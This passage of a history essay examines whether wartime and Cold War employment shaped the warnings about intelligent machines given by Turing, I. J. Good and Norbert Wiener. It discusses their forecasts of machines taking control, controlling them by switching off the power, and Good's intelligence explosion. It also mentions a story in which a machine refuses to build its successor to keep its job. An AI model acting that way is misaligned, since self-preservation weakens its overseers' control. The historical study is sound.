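In late 1948 the government gave Ferranti, a Manchester electrical firm, a contract to build that next computer, a full-scale machine designed by the engineer F. C. Williams, who had led the work on the Baby. The Archives Hub's *University of Manchester Department of Computer Science Collection* traces the contract to the interest of the government's chief scientist, Sir Ben Lockspeiser. In The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *Machines and Men's Minds*, Turing's biographer links the contract to the atomic bomb, which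 Britain had to develop alone after the United States ended cooperation in 1946. Designing the bomb required extensive calculations of how an explosion would compress its core. The biographer thinks the government then forgot about Newman's plans for pure mathematics.

Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, also lists the British bomb project among the outside work for which the Manchester machine was available. This confirms a military use but does not prove that the bomb was the reason for the contract.

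Ferranti installed the computer in February 1951. Turing wrote its first programming manual, and the computer had a random number generator largely because of him. By then he had stepped back from computer development and was using the machine to study how living things grow.

After the war, Turing also did some secret consulting for GCHQ, the successor to the Bletchley Park organisation, until he lost his security clearance because of his 1952 conviction for "gross indecency". Bayley recalled, in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *Secret Speech (2)*, that homosexuality disqualified anyone from secret work by that year. When the consulting began and how much of it Turing did are much less certain. To be safe, this section assumes that GCHQ was paying him in 1951 and checks whether the talks show any sign of it.

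### The pig, the rat and the power switch

The BBC broadcast "Can Digital Computers Think?" on 15 May 1951, as the third of five talks by British computing pioneers. It aired on the Third Programme, the BBC's most intellectual station, where an ordinary broadcast drew about 90,000 listeners.

Turing spent most of the talk arguing that machines could think. A digital computer, he said, can replace any rival calculating machine, so if the brain is also a kind of machine, a computer with the right program will behave like a brain. He expected that by the end of the century people would find it very hard to tell a computer's typed answers from a man's. He also addressed the best-known objection, which goes back to the Victorian mathematician Ada Lovelace, that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing replied that we may give a machine orders without knowing what the results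 will be.

In this reply, Turing used the only openly military image that Gonçalves quotes from either talk. He said that mathematicians like to know exactly what a computer is going to do, and compared this with "planning a military operation". He agreed with Lovelace about computers used in that way, but thought they could be used differently. The comparison therefore describes obedient machines and is not part of his warning about machines taking control, though six years of war work might well have suggested it to him.

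Later, Turing warned that if a machine can think, it might think better than we do. We might keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, but he said we would still feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this with the possibility that the pig or the rat might overtake us. Hardly anyone would dispute that in theory, he said, but we have lived beside them for so long, without their getting much cleverer, that we have stopped worrying. He thought the danger from machines was nearer. If they did overtake us, it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years, which he called "remote but not astronomically remote".

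The word "strategic" doesn't show that Bletchley Park influenced the passage, since people also use it of chess and business. The danger in the rest of the passage is that humans will lose first place among species, which would hurt their pride. Turing did not describe machines killing anyone or an enemy state building them first, and he did not ask for research to stop. He said that humans would be humbled even if the power switch worked, not that it would fail.

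He went on to say that speakers on this subject usually offer a grain of comfort by naming some human trait that no machine could ever imitate, but that he had none to offer. Jones notes that the series repeatedly reassured listeners that these machines were not the "electronic brains" of the newspapers, and that Turing was the exception. Hartree, who spoke first, said that the machine carries out its instructions blindly and without thinking. Newman had some doubts about Lovelace's rule but left them for another occasion. Williams talked about computer memory, and Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge about scientific uses.

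All five men had worked on publicly funded computers, and several had done war work. Hartree had used ENIAC, an American machine built to calculate the paths of artillery shells. Williams had worked on radar, and Newman had seen more of Colossus than Turing had. If people with this background tended to give warnings, the series should have contained more than one. Five speakers are too few to prove much, but comparing them is more useful than looking at Turing alone.

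### The intellectuals, the talking machines and *Erewhon*

The other talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", is harder to date. Its catalogue entry in the Turing Archive dates it to about 1951, which is too imprecise to support an argument that depends on which of the two talks came first. The entry describes it as a lecture to the '51 Society at Manchester, while Gonçalves calls it a BBC broadcast. Both can be right, because the '51 Society was a discussion programme that the BBC made in Manchester.

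Here Turing asked his audience to suppose that intelligent machines were possible and to consider the consequences of building them. He expected great opposition unless religious toleration had advanced a good deal since Galileo. Intellectuals would object for fear of losing their jobs. Turing thought this fear was probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

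He then said that once machine thinking had started, it would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage we would have to expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872).

People quote this last step most often, and Turing named his source for it, Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. His mother remembered that he was particularly fond of the book in his late teens, and thought it had possibly set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. She was writing after his death and guessing at the connection, but his 1950 paper on machine thinking lists Butler's chapters about machines in its bibliography, which gives her guess some support. In 1948 Turing had also met P. N. Furbank, who published a study of Butler that year and became one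 of Turing's closest friends.

Turing's idea of machines conversing probably came from his earlier work. In his 1948 report he stressed that an isolated man develops no intellectual power. If learning machines resemble children, they should gain from company too. In 1949 he joked to *The Times* that a sonnet written by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine. None of this has any obvious link to codebreaking. His remark about intellectuals who feared for their jobs came from a public quarrel that had been going on since 1946.

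### The argument before the Ferranti contract

That quarrel began in October 1946, when Lord Mountbatten, who had been Allied supreme commander in South-East Asia, gave a speech to a meeting of radio engineers about an "electronic brain" and machines that could play chess. Mountbatten had got his information from the NPL, and particularly from Turing's early forecasts, so although the speech looks like a good example of the military promotion that Barbrook describes, the ideas in it came from a scientist.

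The scientists in charge were embarrassed. Hartree wrote to *The Times* to say that the term was misleading. Sir Charles Darwin, who employed Turing as director of the NPL, supported Hartree, explaining that the machines could imitate only the unconscious, automatic part of the brain.

In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, Turing divided the people who would work with the ACE into masters, who would plan its work, and servants, who would feed it cards. He said the masters might refuse to let the machine replace them, and might surround their work with mystery and make excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone made a dangerous suggestion. He called this kind of reaction a very real danger.

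Gonçalves finds the same argument in Turing's work every year from 1947 to 1951. The dates of his statements and jobs are easiest to compare side by side.

| Date | Employer or source of pay | Turing's statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 | King's College, Cambridge | Describes the universal machine, with no warning |
| 1939–45 | Codebreaking agency and related secret work | Talks privately about machine intelligence and "building a brain" |
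| February 1947 | NPL | The machine will replace masters as well as servants |
| 1948 | NPL, while on leave | People, especially intellectuals, won't admit that machines could rival them |
| June 1949 | Manchester, through the Royal Society grant | Machines may eventually compete with the human intellect on equal terms |
| October 1950 | Manchester | People hope machines can't think because they fear losing their commanding position |
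| 1951 | Manchester, where Ferranti has installed its computer | Machines could outstrip us and take control |

Turing's argument did not stay entirely the same. In 1947 he was talking about jobs, and the danger he named was the masters' resistance. In 1948 he first compared machines to a rival species that might supersede us. In these statements, it was not until 1951 that he plainly said he expected machines to take control. Someone defending the relocation argument could point out that his strongest words came after the bomb contract.

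But Turing had made nearly all of this argument before the Ferranti contract. He wrote his 1948 report before he started at Manchester, and it already contains the idea of machines as intellectual rivals, the claim that intellectuals have the most to lose, and the comparison with animals. The 1951 lecture adds the prediction that machines would take control, which comes from Butler. So the contract cannot have given Turing the idea, and there is no sign that it changed his mind.

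Hartree and Darwin, whom Turing had answered in 1947, also wanted the opposite of what he gave them. Both sat on the committee that advised the Royal Society on the Manchester grant, and they were two of the five people who recommended the money that later paid him.

Newman, who held the grant, would also have preferred less controversy. In June 1949 the Manchester neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave a lecture attacking the idea of thinking machines, and Turing answered with his remarks to *The Times*. Newman regretted the row and published a cautious note to calm it. He suggested asking whether anything that could be called thought could be imitated, and recommended starting within mathematics. If Turing had been trying to please his sponsors, he would have said something similar. Instead, he repeated his claims in 1950 and again on the radio.

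Turing's critics brought Cold War politics into the argument. Jefferson warned that the idea of "thinking like machines" suited certain political dogmas and weakened religious beliefs that supported good conduct. Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, asked readers of *The Times* to consider how far the country's rulers might come to share Turing's opinions. Both men treated Turing's views as a kind of ideology and suspected him of undermining Western beliefs.

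### What Turing took from Bletchley Park

The argument predates Ferranti, but the war could still have influenced it, because Turing's statements from 1947 onwards all came after Bletchley Park. This is the strongest case for military influence on him.

In an interview that Banks (1996) published as *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, Good, who joined Hut 8 in May 1941, recalled discussing machine intelligence and automatic chess with Turing. Chess was on people's minds because Bletchley Park recruited chess players, believing they had a gift for codebreaking. Hugh Alexander, who took over Hut 8 from Turing, had twice been British champion. The war therefore surrounded Turing, who wanted to mechanise thinking, with experts on a game that made an obvious first test. This opportunity probably did matter. But Good was speaking fifty years later, and he gave the subject a single sentence, which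 didn't mention machines being dangerous.

Turing's change of mind is better evidence. Hodges reports that Turing suggested in his 1938 Princeton thesis that human intuition might involve steps that no machine of the kind he described in 1936 could carry out. By the end of the war he had dropped that idea and believed that computers offered unlimited scope for artificial intelligence. During those years he had designed a machine that carried out subtle chains of logical deduction, and had seen from Colossus that large-scale electronics could be fast and reliable. Hodges lists three ideas that Turing combined in 1944: the universal machine, the speed of electronics, and the waste of designing a new machine for every task. The first was his own from before the war, the second certainly came from war work, and the third probably did.

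Someone who thinks that no computer could do some kinds of human reasoning has less reason to expect computers to overtake us. The war may have changed Turing's mind about this, and so supplied a premise that the warnings needed. No document records why he changed his mind, and he had been puzzling over mind and matter since a school friend died in 1930. But the timing fits, and it is reasonable to suppose that without the war he would have reached his later view more slowly or held it less firmly.

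But others who saw the same machines drew different conclusions. Donald Michie, who worked on Colossus with Newman and Good, said that Turing's ideas had tremendously inspired a group of the younger codebreakers, including him. He said that most of the scientists and mathematicians there thought it a pity that such a fine mathematical brain should be spoiled by a streak of science fiction. They had the same employer, the same secrets and largely the same evidence as Turing, so military work was clearly not enough to produce his belief in others, though it might have been necessary for him.

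The masters and servants in Turing's 1947 lecture may also reflect his time at Bletchley Park. By Good's count, Newman's section there eventually had at least 16 codebreakers, about six engineers and 273 women from the naval service. Gonçalves connects the lecture with this division between a few planners and many people who did the mechanical work. Turing also mentioned girls who read off values and punched them on to cards. The connection is plausible, but civilian offices divided their work in the same way, and Turing's 1936 paper had already used a human clerk as its model. Even if Turing was drawing on his memory of the war, he used it to make fun of the people in charge.

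The effect of secrecy is harder to assess. None of the five radio speakers mentioned codebreaking, and Turing may have had better grounds for his confidence than he could reveal. But Anderson argues that the rules let former codebreakers pass on general scientific knowledge if they left out where it came from, as Good did in a 1950 book on probability and Newman did when he raised money for his computer. So Turing could have said more about what fast machines had taught him without mentioning codebreaking.

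Turing warned in the talks that machines might take control. He did not give the warning a sceptic might most expect, about governments or armies controlling the machines, although the newest computer in Britain stood in his own university and was available for bomb calculations. If GCHQ was paying him, discretion could explain the omission, as could the Official Secrets Act. He may also simply have been uninterested, since he had said nothing of the kind in 1947 either, before the contract existed. The omission is the best evidence in Turing's case for the strong version of the relocation argument, but it is weak evidence, because each of these explanations would also account for it.

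### Satire, a threat to the civil service, or a forecast

How much a patron could have influenced Turing's warnings also depends on why he made them. Gonçalves reads them as satire, mocking intellectuals who used their position to protect themselves. On this reading, Turing was not much worried about humanity, and he hoped that machines would do to intellectuals' work what earlier machines had done to manual labour. The machines would learn from their own experience, taught by individual people, and so would help spread power more evenly.

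The 1947 lecture strongly supports this reading, as does a Cambridge colleague's memory that Turing often mixed jest and earnest. The reading fits the broadcast of 15 May less well, because Turing said there that we should feel humbled "as a species", which includes everyone, not only professors. The evidence for the hope of spreading power is also thin. Gonçalves bases the idea that individuals would own the machines on a joke that Newman remembered, about proud owners repeating the funny things their machines had said that morning.

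If the satirical reading is right, Turing's relations with his patrons did shape the text, by the route of opposition. He was making fun of the director of his own laboratory. But the quarrel was over whether clever men in authority could be replaced, and war did not come into it. (IBM helped to pay for Gonçalves's research. That no more settles whether the reading is correct than a Treasury grant settles whether Turing was.)

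The historian Jon Agar gives a narrower and more political reading in *The Government Machine* (2003). He studied the British civil service as a kind of machine, in which generalists at the top gave orders and clerks followed rules. Gonçalves quotes Agar as arguing that Turing blurred the line between those who give orders and those who follow them, and so turned the computer into "a direct threat to generalist 'masters'" of the government. This reading fits the lecture well, since Turing was a government scientist speaking about a government computer.

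On Agar's reading, the state matters more than it does in the other two readings, because Turing took from it his model of who commands and who obeys. The warnings would then have a source in government, but in the civil service rather than the armed forces. This reading also puts Turing at odds with the people who paid him, since the Treasury, which funded the Manchester grant, was as good an example as any of rule by generalists. A critic who argues that the text reflects the patron's outlook would have to explain why the patron comes off so badly in it.

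On a plain reading, Turing was making a serious forecast. Jack Copeland, who edited his papers, read the endings of the 1951 talks this way in 2004 and dismissed them as "comic-strip stuff". But Turing argued for his premises, gave rough dates and refused to soften the conclusion. He had also made the comparison with a rival species in the 1948 report, an internal document unpublished in his lifetime, so he was probably not just teasing the public.

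Turing could make a serious forecast and still joke about the people who disliked it. The broadcast of 15 May reads mainly as a forecast, while the lecture to the '51 Society is more satirical. Both talks rely on the forecast in some form, because machines would threaten intellectuals only if they became clever enough.

Who paid Turing matters least on the plain reading, because listeners could judge for themselves whether a computer can copy any other calculating machine, whether the brain is a machine, and whether people can give orders without foreseeing the results. But Turing offered no calculation to show that machines would overtake us within a thousand years. For that claim his audience had to rely on his judgement, which he had formed partly by working with machines he was not allowed to mention.

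## I. J. Good: codebreaking, statistics and the ultraintelligent machine

Good certainly did secret work after the war, whereas the extent of Turing's is uncertain. British intelligence employed Good full-time for most of the 1950s, and he was working at an American defence institute when he drafted his best-known paper on intelligent machines. If military patronage shaped any of the early warnings, it most likely shaped his. Firm evidence also links his secret work to his papers on statistics, which gives us a standard for judging whether such work influenced his writing about machines.

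### Twenty years of defence work

Good finished a doctorate in pure mathematics at Cambridge in 1941. He had two offers of war work and told Banks that he chose codebreaking because it sounded more romantic than the other job, which turned out to be radar. At Bletchley Park he spent two years on German naval messages and two more on the German army's teleprinter messages. He followed Newman to Manchester as a lecturer in 1945, but returned to codebreaking in 1948 and stayed at GCHQ until 1959. He then worked at the Admiralty Research Laboratory and, from 1962 to 1964, at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that worked for the US Defense Department. His division of IDA did mathematical research for the National Security Agency, the American counterpart of GCHQ. Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, calculates that Good spent 20 of his first 26 years after the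 doctorate outside universities, mostly in defence-related work.

Good also advised the government. In his curriculum vitae, Good (2004) lists three official committees on communications and signals that he sat on between 1953 and about 1962, including one at the Ministry of Supply and one at the Ministry of Aviation.

Good told Banks that he joined GCHQ because he disliked lecturing, Cambridge University Press had turned down his first book, and the Cold War was intensifying and he thought he could do more good in government service. Nothing suggests that he regretted it. He was proud of his work at Bletchley Park, where he felt he had helped to save much of the world from tyranny, and in America his car's number plate read 007 IJG. Good fits the relocation argument better than Turing does, because he took defence money and believed, at least in part, in its purpose.

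Good's work at GCHQ is still almost entirely secret. Zabell found only one hint, that Good worked for a time on VENONA, a British and American project to decipher Soviet messages. When Banks asked about those years, Good said it was better not to say anything.

### How codebreaking became statistics

Good became a leading advocate of Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that evidence can raise or lower. This was an odd choice for a pure mathematician in the 1940s, when the most eminent statisticians rejected the approach. Zabell attributes the choice to Good's work in Turing's section, where he had used the approach every day.

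The codebreakers had to judge how strongly a scrap of evidence favoured one setting of the Enigma machine over the others. Turing compared the probability of the evidence if the setting was right with its probability if the setting was wrong. He then took the logarithm of that ratio, so that his staff could add scores instead of multiplying them. Good later called the result the weight of evidence:

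weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀ [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Turing called the unit a deciban. Evidence worth 10 decibans multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by ten, and evidence worth 20 multiplies them by a hundred.

The naval Enigma used three wheels, chosen from a set of eight and placed in order, which gave 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 possible wheel orders. If a codebreaker has no reason to prefer any of them, the odds on a particular order are 1 to 335, or about −25 decibans. If five independent clues then turn up, each twice as probable if this order is right as if it is wrong, each adds 10 × log₁₀ 2, or about 3 decibans. Together they add about 15, which brings the total to about −10 decibans, or odds of roughly 1 to 10, so the order is still probably wrong. Four more clues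 of the same strength would make it more likely right than wrong.

The real method, called Banburismus, used scores of this kind to identify the right-hand wheel, which cut the number of orders from 336 to 42. A single Bombe took about 20 minutes to test each order, so it could test 42 in 14 hours, compared with 112 hours for all 336. Good did not invent the method, but soon after he arrived he persuaded his colleagues to count in half-decibans and round to whole numbers. By his account, this saved about half the work.

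When Good moved to Newman's section in 1943, he took the deciban with him. The staff there had been impressed by any score high enough that chance would produce it only once in 30,000 trials. The two wheels had 1,271 possible settings, so the staff put the odds that the best-scoring one was correct at about 23 to 1. The odds were actually nearer 3 to 1, because they had considered only how rarely chance would produce such a score and ignored how often the correct setting would. Zabell simulated a typical case a thousand times and got average odds of 2.97 to 1.

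After the war Good published these ideas without saying where they came from. The "ban" in "deciban" came from Banbury, where the sheets for Banburismus were printed, but in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) he wrote only that Turing had suggested borrowing the notation of bels and decibels from acoustics and electrical engineering. He thanked Turing, Newman and Michie in the preface, but ordinary readers could not have known that the four men had worked as codebreakers at Bletchley Park.

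He used the same caution in a 1953 paper on estimating how common a species is from a sample. The problem had arisen with three-letter groups that German operators picked from a book. There were 17,576 possible groups, and most had turned up rarely or never. Turing solved the problem by counting how many groups had appeared once, how many twice, and so on. If a group has appeared r times in a sample of N, and n_r is the number of groups that have appeared exactly r times, its estimated probability is (r + 1)/N × n_(r+1)/n_r.

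Suppose that 300 groups appear once and 100 appear twice in a sample of 1,000. The formula gives each group seen once a probability of 2/1,000 × 100/300, or about 1 in 1,500, where simple counting would give 1 in 1,000. It also gives a 30 per cent chance that the next group will be new. Good's paper credited Turing with the formula but did not mention ciphers, and the journal left out its usual line naming the author's employer, which was GCHQ.

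Good kept silent about his war work until 1976. At a conference in 1971, Zabell watched an audience member attack Bayesian methods as having no real practical use. Good could not reply that these methods had helped codebreakers read the German navy's messages.

This is about as well proved as an influence on a scientist's ideas can be. The same formulas appear in wartime documents and in Good's later papers, and Good eventually confirmed the connection. He told Banks that he had already read Keynes on probability and some of the work of the Bayesian physicist Harold Jeffreys, so the war work was not the only influence. But he had no training in statistics, and he learned to apply these ideas to data at Bletchley Park. The formula for rare species works equally well on butterflies, and, as with game theory, borrowing the mathematics did not mean adopting military aims.

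### The lecture at IBM

Around the time Good left GCHQ, IBM hired him for a few weeks to assess the Perceptron, the early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was developing. The device had a grid of sensory points connected at random to a layer of simple units. A trainer strengthened the units that led to a correct answer, so the machine could in principle learn to tell squares from circles without a programmed definition of either.

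Rosenblatt's 1958 article on the Perceptron in the *Psychological Review* names the US Navy's Office of Naval Research as its sponsor. When IBM printed the talk that came out of the visit, it listed Good under the Royal Naval Scientific Service, which also paid GCHQ's scientists. Good was therefore employed by the British navy when he assessed the US-funded machine, though IBM had requested the assessment.

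In his talk *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), Good is polite about the Perceptron but not impressed. He first credits Rosenblatt with choosing a good name and attracting publicity and a $100,000 grant. He also reports that Rosenblatt had withdrawn his mathematical results and that nobody had properly published the experiments. Most of the talk is about the brain. Good lists fifteen of its properties, from the number of neurons to the fact that people can be psychoanalysed, and asks which of them an intelligent machine would need.

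The warning comes on the last page of the text. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which from 1958 meant between about 1972 and 1988. Once somebody had built a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, it could design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which people handed all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer needed to work. This could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

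Good also worried that the transition to intelligent machines would be too sudden. He thought that an artificial brain would be of little use until it was near the "critical size", so the world might pass very quickly from having no good machines to having many excellent ones. He therefore especially valued attempts to imitate intelligence on ordinary computers, because they would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

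The words "explosion" and "critical size" sound like the language of nuclear weapons, and they are the most likely trace of the Cold War in the talk. But Turing had already used the comparison in his 1950 paper on machine thinking, where he likened an unoriginal mind to an atomic pile, or reactor, below critical size, in which a disturbance soon dies away, and asked whether a machine could be made to go beyond that point. Good could have taken the image from him. The image also suits a process that feeds on itself, and Good used it to describe how quickly machines would improve, not what an enemy might do with them. He probably picked up the vocabulary from living in the atomic age, and he did not need to work for GCHQ to do so.

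Good's account of the danger is even harder to trace to an employer. He describes a danger from the machines to the whole human race, and his remedy is to give them the right aim. He did not suggest that the British or Americans should build them first, and in this talk, at least, he did not mention war.

### The case for the ultraintelligent machine

Good developed the idea in talks at the University of California in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. He completed a first draft of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in April 1963, while he was at IDA, and revised it slightly in May 1964. By the time it was published (Good, 1965), he had moved to Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory.

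Good told Banks that the Perceptron and *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), by the psychologist Donald Hebb, had provoked him to write the paper. Hebb proposed that the brain represents an idea by a large group of neurons that are active together, which he called a cell assembly. Good added smaller groups, which he called subassemblies, that stay active for a while after the larger one breaks up, and suggested that they help one thought lead to another. Most of the paper is about this theory and its use in building a machine that can remember and understand language.

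In the few lines that made the paper famous, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He adds that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

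The conclusion doesn't follow as surely as Good's "unquestionably" suggests. A machine might be able to improve its own design, but each improvement might be harder than the last. If successive redesigns raised its ability by 50 per cent, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, it would never reach two and a half times its original ability. Good gives no reason to rule this out. Readers can see this gap, and work out whether it can be repaired, without knowing who employed him.

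His condition about control is also weaker than the one in the IBM talk. In 1958 he wanted people to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Here he relies on the machine to explain how people can control it, which will help only if the machine is already cooperative, and he does not say how to make it so.

Good thought it curious that writers so seldom made the point about the last invention outside science fiction, and said it was sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously. He mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good argued that this would not stop the process, because the machine could gradually improve itself. He also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains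 by the usual method. Good took this remark as proof that highly intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion. He thought that if a machine could match a person's intelligence, one costing twice as much could probably go far beyond it.

The paper points to other origins for the warning, in science fiction and in a public argument about whether intelligent machines were worth building. Good's temperament is another. He liked to speculate, and did not need defence funding to wonder what would happen if machines designed machines. In 1962 he edited *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of what he called partly baked ideas, and he went on collecting them for years. In the 1965 paper he suggested that some whales might be ultraintelligent.

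Good also had to explain why anyone should pay for an ultraintelligent machine. He started from another writer's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes", while a realistic budget would be about a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million. Even a tiny chance of such a large benefit would justify the expense.

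But Good said it was uncertain whether the machine would help people or do enormous harm. It might give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make us redundant. He also asked whether the machine could feel pain and whether it would be right to dismantle it once it was obsolete. He thought people would fear and respect such machines, and perhaps even love them. He insisted that these questions were real and urgent.

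The paper is partly an appeal for money. Good hoped that impressive results from people and computers working closely together would encourage large grants by about 1980. The search for patrons may have led him to exaggerate when he promised that the machine would be worth a million Keyneses. But it doesn't explain why he added that the machine might make humanity redundant, since that warning had no obvious use in attracting funding.

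### A wartime method in the 1965 paper

Good does not mention war, weapons or the Soviet Union where he makes his case for the machine. The only sign of his employer is a note thanking Mrs Euthie Anthony of IDA for typing the paper. The note is worth about zero decibans, the unit Good used to measure weight of evidence, because someone working at IDA would be about equally likely to thank its typist whether or not the institute had influenced the argument.

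The absence of war from the paper also proves little, because Good had spent years publishing the results of secret work under innocent descriptions and could have done the same here. Looking for the secret work itself is a better test, and some of it appears in the technical sections.

When Good discusses how a machine might choose between two documents, he says that the final log-odds equal the initial log-odds plus the sum of the weights of evidence, the same calculation as for the wheel orders. He also says that one of the main difficulties in designing a machine that can remember things is estimating the probabilities of events that have never occurred, which Turing had faced with the three-letter groups.

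Rectangling, a method Newman's section used against the German army's teleprinter cipher machine, is an even closer match. Each of the machine's wheels carried a pattern of 0s and 1s, and two of the wheels had 41 and 31 positions. To recover their patterns, the codebreakers drew up a table with 41 rows and 31 columns. Each number in the table was evidence of whether the first wheel's mark for that row and the second wheel's mark for that column were the same or different. The codebreakers guessed the first wheel's pattern, used it to work out what each row suggested for each mark of the second wheel, and accepted the majority result. They then used the second pattern to correct the first, and repeated both steps until neither pattern changed.

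The 1965 paper uses the same arithmetic as rectangling to sort a library's index terms and documents into related groups. The terms are the rows of a table and the documents are its columns. Good gives each row a value of +1 or −1, perhaps at random, combines the rows to choose a sign for each column, uses the columns to correct the rows, and repeats these two steps until the total stops changing.

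In this paper Good was very likely reusing a method he knew from the war. He had co-written the secret 1945 report that explains rectangling, and in 1965 he was not free to cite it. He may instead have got the idea from information retrieval, since he describes his procedure as closest to one by another researcher in that field. Zabell connects rectangling with Good's 1965 book on estimating probabilities but does not mention this paper.

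Good's experience of large machines may also have mattered. He told Banks that he had doubted whether Colossus, with about 2,500 electronic valves, could work, and had then watched it become highly reliable. Like Turing, he had reason to expect more of electronics than most people did. But at Manchester he still underestimated the need for computers, believing that one would be enough for all the calculations in the British Isles.

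Codebreaking therefore influenced the paper's ideas, so the paper is not a purely civilian work. But this influence is in the passages about memory, documents and probability. The warning about an intelligence explosion does not depend on any of the wartime formulas. It depends on a definition and on the claim that designing machines is an intellectual activity, neither of which came from codebreaking. Good may also have brought the idea of machines outthinking people from Bletchley Park, but he would have got it from his talks with Turing, not from the work itself.

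### "Survival" and "extinction"

One sentence in the paper, the first, sounds like the Cold War: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good does not explain it there, but two pages later he says that the machines might solve the problems created by "microbes and men" and will give humanity a good chance of surviving. According to the Gizmodo account, which the writer James Barrat adapted from his book on AI risk, the problems Good had in mind included the nuclear arms race, pollution and war.

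Secrecy can't explain why Good left this out of the paper, because the arms race was public knowledge. He may have thought it too obvious to mention, since readers in the mid-1960s hardly needed to be told what might threaten human survival. His talk in California took place in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis may have influenced him, but he does not mention it in making his case, and he may have written the sentence months later.

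In his 1958 IBM talk, Good had already warned that the machines might exterminate the human race. He did not say then that survival depended on building them, and he welcomed work that would lengthen the transition. By 1963 he also hoped that the machines would rescue humanity, and so he called for them to be built early. If the Cold War shaped either the warning or the hope, the evidence is better for the hope.

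Even that would be an effect of the Cold War, not necessarily of military patronage. Millions of people who had never worked for a defence ministry feared nuclear war. Good wrote about the survival of "man", not of the West, and he did not ask for a machine that would help one side win. His employers may have made the danger more vivid to him. But defence bodies paid him in both 1958 and 1963, so the source of his pay alone can't explain why he changed his emphasis.

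The relocation argument is only about where the fear of superintelligent machines came from. A critic could answer that the hope that such a machine will save us matters more today. If that hope came out of nuclear fear, then part of the case for building AI quickly has Cold War roots. That may be true, and it would support Barbrook's view that the Cold War encouraged promises about thinking machines.

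Good later changed his mind about the sentence. Barrat reports that in an autobiographical statement written late in life, Good placed the words in the Cold War and suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. This evidence is secondhand, and Good was looking back over more than thirty years. He may also have meant only that he wrote the sentence during the Cold War, not that the Cold War was his reason for writing it.

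Good's reversal nevertheless fits poorly with the idea that defence money produced the warnings. He wrote his most hopeful sentence about the machine while at IDA, and reached his bleakest judgement decades after leaving. In between he was a university professor, and the main research grant in his curriculum vitae, from 1970 to 1989, came from the National Institutes of Health.

Of everything in Good's warnings, the remark about international competition looks most like a lesson from the Cold War. It describes rivals who cannot stop because each expects the other to go on. Good had spent sixteen years in British and American defence work during such a contest, and it probably taught him something about how rival states behave, though he could also have learned this from newspapers. His employers wanted to help their own side compete, but Good had come to think that the competition would prevent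 anyone from stopping the machines.

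## Norbert Wiener: from gun control to warnings about machines

Good's codebreaking shaped his statistics much more than his warning. Wiener's warning seems more closely connected to his military work, because cybernetics grew partly out of a wartime attempt to predict bombers' movements, and his best-known warning depends on ideas from cybernetics. He is the only one of the three who publicly broke with the military, so his work may have had military roots without reflecting the military's outlook.

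### Aiming ahead of the aircraft

Wiener volunteered for war research in September 1940, when the German air raids on Britain were at their height. That December the new National Defense Research Committee, which paid civilian scientists to work on weapons, gave him a contract to study how to aim anti-aircraft guns. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes him as happy to do work that could help win the war. He hired the engineer Julian Bigelow, and they reported to Warren Weaver, the mathematician who ran the committee's work on fire control (the aiming and timing of guns).

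A heavy shell could take 20 seconds to reach a high-flying bomber. A plane flying at 100 yards a second covers 2,000 yards in that time, so the gunners had to fire at where they expected it to be. Wiener (1942) explained in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* that the simplest method was to measure the plane's velocity, multiply it by the shell's time of flight, and add the result to the plane's present position. But an error of 3 yards a second in the measured speed would put the shell 60 yards off, and Wiener counted a burst more than 40 yards away as a miss. The instruments and their operators always made errors, and no pilot could fly perfectly straight.

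Wiener first designed a circuit that extended the curve of the plane's path. When he simulated it on a mechanical computer at MIT, it predicted straight flight well but overshot enormously at sharp turns. Adjusting it to predict straight flight better made it worse at turns, so he turned to statistics to find the best compromise.

Wiener's new method assumed that the wobbles in a plane's track were not entirely random. A pilot who drifts off course notices the error and steers back. The crew on the ground turn handwheels to keep a telescope pointed at the plane. Both use feedback, meaning they measure the gap between the actual and intended results and act to reduce it. Engineers call a machine that does this a servomechanism. People and machines take time to respond, so they tend to correct late and go too far. The resulting wobble can have a pattern that a forecaster can use.

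The forecast worked like this:

1. Record the plane's position every second.
2. Multiply its movement in each second by its movement some seconds later, and average the products over the whole flight. A large positive average means that a drift usually continues, while an average near zero means that the earlier movement gives little clue to the later one. Repeat this for each time gap.
3. From these averages, calculate how much weight to give each of the latest eleven positions. The best weights are those that make the average squared distance between forecast and plane as small as possible.
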